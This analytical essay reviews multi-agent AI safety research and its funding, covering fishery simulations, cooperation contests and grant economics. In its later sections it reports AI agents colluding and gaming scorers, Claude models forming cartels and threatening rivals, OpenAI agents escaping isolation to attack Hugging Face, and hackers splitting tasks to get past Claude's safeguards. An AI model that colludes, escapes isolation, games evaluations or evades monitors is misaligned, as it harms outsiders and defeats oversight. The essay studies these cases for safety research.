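Four students at the University of Amsterdam repeated the fishing experiment with about 70 hours of computing time. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) found that the retested models passed or failed as before. Of the four models the students added, DeepSeek-V3 kept fish in the lake for a year, but GPT-4o-mini and two small Qwen models failed. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but lasted the full year when given the extra sentence about what would happen if everyone took too much. The original finding therefore held for these models, although three runs per model in one setting is a fairly light test.

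The experiments with mixed groups are more important for multi-agent safety. Groups of five GPT-4 Turbo agents always survived the year, but when GPT-4o-mini replaced one of them, no group survived, and the lake lasted less than four months on average. Groups of four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent always survived. Testing each model only with copies of itself would have made DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 Turbo look equally safe.

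*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports a further test, using models released after both studies. Rehm, who works at Meta, changed the fishery so that each agent needed seven units of fish per round and had to leave if it ran out of food and savings. Some groups could also pass laws, which agents wrote as short computer programs and put to a vote. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times each.

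When the lake could feed all five agents, groups without laws lasted all 12 rounds without starvation in 52.5 per cent of runs, compared with 75 per cent for groups that could pass laws. Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons and found that this difference could be due to chance. When the lake could no longer feed all five, the figures were zero for groups without laws and 2.5 per cent for groups that could pass them.

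The 52.5 per cent is close to GPT-4o's result in the original study, but the two figures measure different things because a single case of starvation counts as failure here. Several newer models still failed often when there was enough fish. More capable models were available in September 2026, and this result does not show whether they would also fail.

In Rehm's experiment, extra reasoning time raised success under scarcity from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, but every successful group had reduced its membership so that the remaining agents could eat. Rehm's measure counts starvation as failure but allows deliberate expulsion. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) uses a different game, in which agents contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish those who don't. Models built for reasoning contributed less themselves and avoided paying to punish others. We therefore can't assume that better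 reasoning will make groups of agents more cooperative.

Researchers have also used GovSim to test their own methods. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used it with groups of three and five agents built on GPT-4.1 and other models. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removed the discussions and the hint about everyone taking too much, because the hint would have supplied the reasoning that the paper's method was supposed to produce.

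These uses are by researchers, and none shows that a developer changed a model because of GovSim. Its influence on funders is easier to trace. Hammond and colleagues described GovSim in the report that helped to inspire the 2026 joint call. In that call, the funders ask for more realistic environments than GovSim, a demand that the simulation may have helped to create.

### Prompts, training data and the meaning of a survival rate

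A language model might conserve the fish in the lake because it has read about overfishing or because the instructions hint that it should. Piatti and colleagues tried to write instructions that encouraged neither cooperation nor greed. They also used three settings with the same arithmetic, partly to test whether the results depended on the fishing scenario. Models did better at the lake than on the pasture or the river, and the researchers suggested that the lake was simpler because agents had to think about only one quantity.

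Curvo and colleagues tested the objection more directly by replacing the lake with a shared house, where rubbish piles up and the residents must give up time to remove it. The mathematics was the same, but of the 11 models tested in both settings, three survived every run at the lake and eight survived every run in the house. Agents in the house sometimes discussed taking turns, which they never did at the lake. The researchers suspected that models had learned from their training data that people share household chores. Translating the fishing instructions into Japanese made little difference.

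Several small models could sustain cooperation in a problem with the same mathematical structure as the lake problem but a more helpful story, which seriously weakens the claim that only the largest models can do so. A developer couldn't use a model's survival rate at the lake to predict how it would behave in, for example, a market for computing power.

Rehm tested how the wording of instructions affects agents' votes. He kept the law, the situation and the form of the vote fixed, and changed only a short note at the end of the instructions. Across 5,760 votes, agents' support for a law that removed them from the group ranged from 2.5 to 91 per cent, depending on a single sentence.

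In a second experiment, the same kind of removal passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named the victim at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen in a future crisis. Agents that could read the law's full code still voted differently in the two cases, though most could describe the removal in their own words.

I think this is a better use of language-model experiments than ranking models by survival. A platform's designer can control what a model sees before it votes, but not what it learned in training. The finding will be useful if later models respond to the ballot in the same way, even if they become more or less willing to remove members overall.

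### Two contests for cooperative agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation also backed two contests at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. Entrants in both had to build agents that would cooperate with unfamiliar partners, so the contests come closer than any other funded projects to comparing small trained agents with language models.

| | Melting Pot, 2023 | Concordia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
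| Agents | Small agents, mostly trained by trial and error | Agents built on one language model, Gemma 2 |
| Entries | 672 submissions from 117 teams | 878 submission attempts by 197 participants |
| Teams in the final evaluation | 23 | 25 |
| Hidden tests | 51 scenarios in four game worlds | 14 scenarios in five text-based settings |
| Main measure | Average reward of the team's own agents | Elo rating, based on comparisons between entries |
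| Result | Eight teams beat the best earlier method | Five agents clearly beat a simple "rational" agent |

The submission counts are a poor measure of relative interest, because more than 600 people took part in Melting Pot, three times as many as in Concordia, and the two contests had different limits on how often entrants could submit. The last row isn't a fair comparison either, because the contests measured entrants against different standards.

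In *Melting Pot Contest* (2024), Trivedi, Khan and colleagues acknowledge a grant and sponsorship from the Foundation. Each team supplied agents for four worlds, including an arena for the prisoner's dilemma and a world in which somebody has to clean up a shared area. In the tests, a team's agents met bots that neither they nor their designers had encountered. The team's agents were sometimes the majority and had to accommodate a few unfamiliar bots, and sometimes the minority and had to fit in.

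The organisers converted rewards to a scale on which the worst earlier method scored 0 and the best scored 1. If those two methods earned 20 and 70 points per agent, and a new team's agents earned 75, the team would score (75 − 20)/(70 − 20) = 1.1. The bots' rewards didn't count, so the score would be the same even if the team's agents had taken everything the bots had.

Some teams did something like this. In one recorded case, two agents from the same team killed the only outsider and then shared the territory peacefully. High-scoring teams often left the bots badly off. The winner used hand-written rules for each world and no learning. The organisers had expected learning agents and admitted that they hadn't anticipated how hand-written ones could exploit the scoring.

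*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis partly by the same researchers, makes it still harder to treat the ranking as a measure of cooperation. It estimates how well each entry handles seven demands, such as reciprocity and following conventions, and each entry's "base chance", or how well it does where a demand is absent. To predict an entry's score in a scenario, its model multiplies seven numbers, one per demand, using the base chance for any demand the scenario lacks.

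For example, suppose entry A has a base chance of 0.95 but only 0.4 for reciprocity, while entry B has 0.85 and 0.8 (all invented numbers). If a scenario requires only reciprocity, A's predicted score is 0.95⁶ × 0.4 = 0.29 and B's is 0.85⁶ × 0.8 = 0.30. If a scenario requires none of the seven, A gets 0.95⁷ = 0.70 and B gets 0.85⁷ = 0.32. A would easily win a contest with equal numbers of both scenarios, although its chance for reciprocity is half of B's.

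Tešić and colleagues found this kind of pattern in the real entries. Higher-scoring entries had higher base chances, while some lower-scoring ones were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The estimates are rough, because few scenarios tested some of the demands and the model predicted some entries badly, but they match what the organisers saw in the recordings.

The Melting Pot organisers planned to apply these lessons to Concordia. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which most scenarios were designed so that an agent would do well only if it found gains it could share with others. The acknowledgements list the Foundation and Google DeepMind as sponsors of the contest. Staff from both helped to write the paper, so it isn't an outside assessment.

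Concordia's agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike for higher wages, played games on a reality show and negotiated an alliance between two villages. They could attempt anything they could describe in words, and a language model acting as "game master" decided the result. All entrants had to use the same version of Gemma 2, a fairly small model from Google, so that nobody could win by paying for a better one. Entrants competed on the program around the model, which could, for example, give it a memory or do its calculations.

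The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result) to 1 (the highest). Agents had particular trouble with scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each of which lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best entries differed from the simple rational agent mainly in their ability to persuade. This isn't entirely reassuring, since an agent can also use persuasion to exploit others.

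The hidden scenarios didn't prevent overfitting, in which an agent does well on the examples its designer practised with but badly on new ones. Several entrants reported much higher scores during development than in the final tests. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that overfitting might partly explain the low scores, and that Gemma 2 sometimes produced meaningless answers. Their results therefore don't show how well language models in general can cooperate, and a stronger model might do much better. The contest's code is public, so researchers can test one on the same scenarios.

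Neither contest shows that one kind of agent is more useful for safety research. Replacing small agents with language models made the situations richer, but the organisers still had trouble telling whether they had measured cooperation or skill at the contest. Melting Pot's most lasting result is probably its evidence that a reasonable-looking score can reward agents that harm outsiders. That lesson is useful for designing testbeds with any kind of agent.

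### Theorems and the models they are meant to describe

The theory grants are harder to judge by counting users, but two lines of work from Conitzer's group at Carnegie Mellon have now been tested in experiments. Tewolde, one of the Foundation's doctoral fellows, worked on both.

The theorem on contracts, mediators and the two other mechanisms assumes that players are rational and that the mechanism works as described. The earlier contract for the fishing lake set a payment of 3, but any payment above 2 makes holding back the better choice, whatever the other company does. Suppose a company that overfishes alone must pay *t* to the other. If the other company holds back, overfishing earns 5 − *t* and holding back earns 3, so *t* must be more than 2. If the other company overfishes, holding back earns *t* and overfishing earns 1, so *t* must be more than 1.

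A designer can also use the theory to see what happens when an assumption fails. If inspectors catch only a quarter of the overfishing, for example, the expected payment is *t*/4, so the contract must set *t* above 8 to have the same effect on a company that cares only about its average earnings. A survey of language models couldn't provide that threshold, which won't change when developers release new models.

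But the theorem doesn't describe how current models play. Rational players would always cooperate under such a contract, whereas Tewolde's six models didn't always cooperate with contracts and cooperated far less with a reputation system. A platform that relied on the theorem alone might have chosen a reputation system and got less cooperation than it expected.

The second line of work concerns agents that play against near-copies of themselves. Suppose a company's agent assigns probability *s* to its opponent making the same choice, whichever choice it makes. If it holds back, its expected payoff is 3*s*, because it gets 3 when the other agent also holds back and nothing otherwise. If it overfishes, it gets 1 when the other agent also overfishes and 5 otherwise, so its expected payoff is *s* + 5(1 − *s*) = 5 − 4*s*. Holding back is better when 3*s* > 5 − 4*s*, which means *s* is above 5/7,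 or about 71 per cent.

Apart from the philosophical dispute about such reasoning, the calculation assumes that the agent has a good estimate of *s*. Language models don't meet this condition, since even an arbitrary similarity score made them cooperate. An attacker could presumably exploit such a model by claiming to be similar to it. The theory was useful because it identified what should have influenced the models' choices, and the experiment showed that it didn't.

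As with GovSim, the clearest users of this work so far are researchers and the sponsors of the joint call. Platforms would need to support contracts between agents before anyone could see whether the theorem helps in practice.

Barfuss's project studies public goods games in much larger groups. In these games, each member can pay into a fund that grows and is then divided equally. In December 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation listed one output from the project, "Collective Cooperative Intelligence", which was then forthcoming in *PNAS*, the journal of the American National Academy of Sciences.

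For example, suppose each member has one coin, and the fund triples whatever it receives and splits the total equally among all members. Everyone ends up with three coins if all contribute, and one if nobody does. But a member who contributes a coin gets back only 3/5 of it in a group of five, and only 3/100 in a group of 100. Barfuss asks when learning agents will cooperate despite these low returns.

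This question matters for large populations of agents, and researchers can't answer it by repeatedly testing pairs. The project's value will depend on whether its conditions for cooperation also hold for language models, which don't learn from rewards during a game as the theory's agents do.

### Projects still too recent to judge

In March 2025, Tilli wrote that many of the Foundation's grants were for unfinished projects whose long-term effects were still hard to judge. For example, the three largest grants for work on language models went to Jaques and Levine's benchmark of negotiation and deception, which was due to finish in 2025, and to projects by Chakraborty and Wellman and by Kleiman-Weiner, which both run until 2026. In December 2024, the Foundation listed no outputs for either of the projects ending in 2026.

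While Khan was studying opponent shaping, related but independent work produced a version of the Melting Pot scenarios that needs less computing power. Other laboratories can now run the scenarios more cheaply, which may matter more than any one result from a £10,000 grant.

Wellman's project could help with a problem that both contests exposed. He and Chakraborty plan to measure how much agents take others' welfare into account and how competently they improve everyone's welfare, in both small learning agents and language models. If their measures work, Melting Pot's winner would lose points for harming the bots, and a GovSim agent that saved the lake through good planning would get credit for the planning without being counted as altruistic.

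Taylor's research on spite, which started in 2025, needs a different test of success. If spiteful training examples have a lasting effect, a developer could remove them or watch for the effect during training. Researchers would then have to check whether the effect appears in other models and persists when the trained model interacts with agents that are not spiteful.

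## What outside money adds: companies' incentives and the supply of researchers

A grant adds something only if the work would not have happened without it. AI companies might pay for research on interacting agents without grants, since they want to sell agents that work. And if few people can do the research well, extra money won't produce much more of it.

### Costs that no single company bears

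The sponsors of the 2026 joint call judge proposals partly on "philanthropic fit", which Schmidt Sciences explains as a "clear market, coordination, or incentive failure" that makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. A proposal to stop one retailer's warehouse agents from getting in each other's way would probably fail this test, because the retailer already loses money whenever they do. A proposal for a method of tracing a failure through agents that belong to five companies would fit the criterion much better.

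Suppose ten companies run equal numbers of agents in the same online marketplace, and a method for stopping errors from spreading between agents would cost $2 million to develop. It would save each company $500,000, or $5 million in all. The research is worth doing, but a company that paid for it alone would lose $1.5 million, whereas it would save $500,000 if somebody else paid. If one company ran more than 40 per cent of the agents, it would save more than $2 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the research alone. The case for outside money is therefore weaker in a market that one company dominates.

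Companies can also share the cost, as some did when they helped start the AI Safety Fund, but only two of the fund's grants so far are known to have gone to multi-agent research.

Shared standards are harder to fix this way. Schmidt Sciences argues in its research agenda for the call that protocols for agents "tend to prioritise utility over security", and that companies adopt them partly because others already have. A company that delayed its protocol by six months for security tests might find that everyone had settled on another.

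Companies sometimes profit from the failure. For example, sellers whose agents keep prices high together have no reason to pay for a collusion detector, even jointly. A government could change that by making them liable for the harm, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, published in September 2026, recommends liability rules, insurance and procurement standards. If such rules worked well, companies would have to pay for prevention and philanthropists could spend their money elsewhere. But a court can't divide the blame among several companies unless someone can work out whose agent caused what, and the joint call funds research on that problem.

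### What companies do without grants

Most groups of agents in use today have a single principal, as the sponsors of the call acknowledge, so that principal suffers much of the harm when they fail. Anthropic has already dealt with one such problem itself. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how its Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition between agents. Anthropic attributed this to training for business tasks and for resistance to hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. A real cartel would have harmed mostly outsiders, so a company's concern for its customers and reputation can evidently protect other people too.

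Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), still finds little multi-agent testing in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. He lists only Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5. Companies may run other tests in private, in which case a grant for similar work would at least make the results public.

Companies have a stronger reason to improve teamwork between agents than to study how groups of them go wrong. Anderson expects developers to do more multi-agent training as they prepare agents for larger tasks. A grant that improved cooperation in general could therefore pay for something companies already want, and could also make dangerous groups of agents more capable. CAIF tries to screen for both problems in its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* by asking how likely it is that someone else would soon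 do very similar work, and whether the research might contribute to more dangerous systems.

Screening can't remove the second problem. A testbed in which agents spend a simulated month bargaining would also be a good place to train them to bargain. The joint call's sponsors welcome open tools, which companies could use without paying. Critics made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants. Research on detecting collusion seems safer, although a developer that penalised agents whenever a published detector caught them might teach them to evade the detector.

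### Evidence from the summer of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had worked together on ways to fool the evaluation's scoring. The agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

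The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Some details may therefore be wrong, but they established that frontier agents can organise themselves in large numbers without permission and harm an outside company.

This supports the case for multi-agent research better than it supports the argument about divided costs. All the agents worked for OpenAI, which had good reason to keep them apart. But Hugging Face suffered the attack, so OpenAI did not bear the full cost of its mistake. If a company that controls every agent can fail this badly, several companies that each control a few will probably find prevention harder.

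The joint call would probably not fund the most direct remedy, better isolation inside one company's systems, because it excludes solutions that depend on a single principal. Methods for detecting coordination from a fraction of the agents' messages would be eligible if they also worked when the agents belonged to different companies.

Anderson published his post on 26 August, the same day as METR's report, and relied on a talk that OpenAI researchers had given earlier that month. He also discusses a British government test in which copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs, and a hacking group that used Claude in 2025. The hackers got round Anthropic's safeguards by splitting their campaign into harmless-looking tasks, a danger that Hammond and colleagues had described. Anderson's main conclusion for research is that tests and monitoring have to cover groups of agents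 as well as single ones.

Anderson also worries that copies of a model will fail at the same time. Suppose 100 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving on a given day. If their failures are unrelated, more than ten will almost never misbehave on the same day. If a single cause affects them all, the whole group will misbehave on one day in 100. An average of one agent a day misbehaves in either case, so an evaluator who tested agents separately would see no difference. He recommends monitoring agents with a different model, ideally from a different family.

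He also argues that unsanctioned groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because an agent with a modest goal has less need of help. This claim is more speculative. By his own account, the July incident is mixed evidence, because the agents kept to a narrow aim. He thought they were trying to get the answers to their tests, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked.

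Anderson also describes a trade-off in training. Agents that learn to defer to their teammates may collude more readily, while agents that learn to compete may threaten or sabotage one another. Outside researchers could study this in models they train themselves, but they would also need to know how the companies train theirs. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under another agent contributed to the July incident. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar training but can't confirm it, and grants won't give outside researchers access to that information.

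OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the evaluation and used models with weakened refusals, so the incident is not typical of ordinary deployment. CAIF also had an interest in the lessons Anderson drew, since it had just closed applications for a funding call on the same subject.

### A sponsor with agents of its own

Google DeepMind is helping to pay for research that may expose faults in Google's products. Its stated reason is that "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone", and it says a diverse community of independent researchers will make safety standards more transparent and robust. Both claims are plausible, and a company that profits from a technology arguably should help pay for research on its risks. But a sponsor can also influence which risks researchers choose to study.

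The published terms leave unclear how much influence Google DeepMind has. The sponsors consider applications jointly, and whichever sponsor funds a project may add limits or guidance to the final award documents. The terms don't specify who makes the final choice, whether Google DeepMind stands aside from proposals about Google's products, or whether a sponsor can delay publication. Schmidt Sciences normally gives its money as a gift and claims no ownership of the results. A team planning to test Google's agents might reasonably prefer an award from Schmidt Sciences to one from Google.

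The research agenda doesn't obviously protect Google. It cites A2A, which Google launched in 2025, as an example of a protocol that puts usefulness before security. However, the call excludes "agentic inequality and power concentration", which includes gaps in who can deploy capable agents. Any large AI company has an interest in that topic. The sponsors describe the topic as a distinct agenda, and there is no public evidence that Google asked for the exclusion.

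A stricter arrangement would let companies pay without choosing the recipients. According to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million in money and other resources in October 2026 to a programme for mathematicians, and the Simons Foundation will manage it and make the awards. The companies still have some influence over the subject, because OpenAI wants the programme to help mathematicians examine results that OpenAI recently published.

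Outside funding does not make researchers fully independent, because those who need a company's records still depend on its cooperation. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, although it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they say they considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future when making some drafting decisions. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI did not have to make so much detail public.

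CAIF has its own ties to Google DeepMind. Thore Graepel, a senior scientist at the company, joined CAIF's board in October 2025, according to a copy of the foundation's announcement on Longterm Wiki. Graepel was one of Dafoe's co-authors on the 2020 paper. A funder that refused all such ties would lose some of the people best qualified to judge proposals.

### Many applicants and few supervisors

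The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) chose 16 doctoral fellows for 2025 and 14 for 2026. Its figures for first-round applications conflict. *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives 177, but Tilli gave 150 two months later. The correct number is probably 177, because CAIF says that applications then rose by 35 per cent to 240, and a rise from 150 would be 60 per cent. The lower figure may have been an early or rough count.

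The foundation also helped pay for a three-month fellowship that AI Safety South Africa ran in Cape Town until April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* reports that about one applicant in 100 got a place, so roughly 1,000 people must have applied.

| Programme | Applications | Places | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD fellowship, 2025 | 177 | 16 | 9% |
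| PhD fellowship, 2026 | 240 | 14 | 6% |
| Cape Town fellowship, 2026 | About 1,000 | 10 | About 1% |

The large number of applicants to these programmes does not show that the field lacks only money, because the programmes are for people at the start of their careers and many applicants may not have been suitable. When CAIF looked for people to lead research projects in 2024, it left more than half its grant budget unspent. The most likely explanation is that many people want to enter the field but few are ready to direct research in it.

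For its ten fellows, the Cape Town programme named eight mentors, including Conitzer, Kleiman-Weiner and Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind. At that ratio, accepting a tenth of the applicants would have required about 80 mentors. Kleiman-Weiner also supervised the two MATS scholars whom CAIF supported, at a cost of $34,147 according to Tilli and Eddington.

Past grants have produced some supervisors. Six of the 16 fellows for 2025 and three of the 14 for 2026 named an adviser who had held a CAIF grant or worked on one. Two of the six from 2025 work with Christian Schroeder de Witt, whose postdoctoral post at Oxford was funded by CAIF from 2021. Two other fellows from 2025 went on to help run the Cape Town programme, Claude Formanek as a research manager and Ratip Emin Berker as an assistant mentor. This way of adding people who can teach others is slow, since Schroeder de Witt's students became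 fellows more than three years after his grant.

CAIF has also tried to recruit from other subjects. It paid for up to six places in the 2025 fellowship at PIBBSS, a programme that studies parallels between intelligent behaviour in nature and in machines. These were for people who already knew about cooperation, collective behaviour or multi-agent systems. PIBBSS offered $300 for each referral who became a fellow, which suggests that it didn't expect ordinary advertising to reach all the right people.

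The Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellowship has become much less generous. For 2025, the foundation offered up to $40,000 a year plus tuition, according to its *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by October 14th*. For 2026, only applicants ranked in the top 1 per cent could receive up to $40,000 a year for living expenses, the foundation says. Fellows in 2027 will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, but no tuition or living costs.

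Fourteen fellows on the 2027 terms would cost about $106,000 a year, not counting equipment and travel to CAIF's events. Sixteen on the full 2025 stipend would have cost $640,000 before tuition. The 2027 fellowship may draw students who already have funding into research on cooperation, but it won't pay for anyone to start a doctorate.

A narrow subject may also make researchers seem scarcer than they are. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects in fields from mathematics to cognitive science. The round covered alignment in general, so the figures don't show how many applicants could write a good proposal on interacting agents, but they suggest that a funder open to many disciplines can find dozens of projects worth funding.

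The joint call should provide better evidence about multi-agent safety in particular. Its sponsors appear to have published no application numbers, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no awards as of 26 October 2026. The $10 million would fund ten projects at the maximum of $1 million, or 33 at $300,000. Grants can cover the salaries of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, so an experienced researcher could use one to train others. If the sponsors spend the full amount and still reject strong proposals, more money would help. If they award much less, either too few people could do the work or the rules excluded too many who could, and someone would have to read the rejected proposals to find out which.
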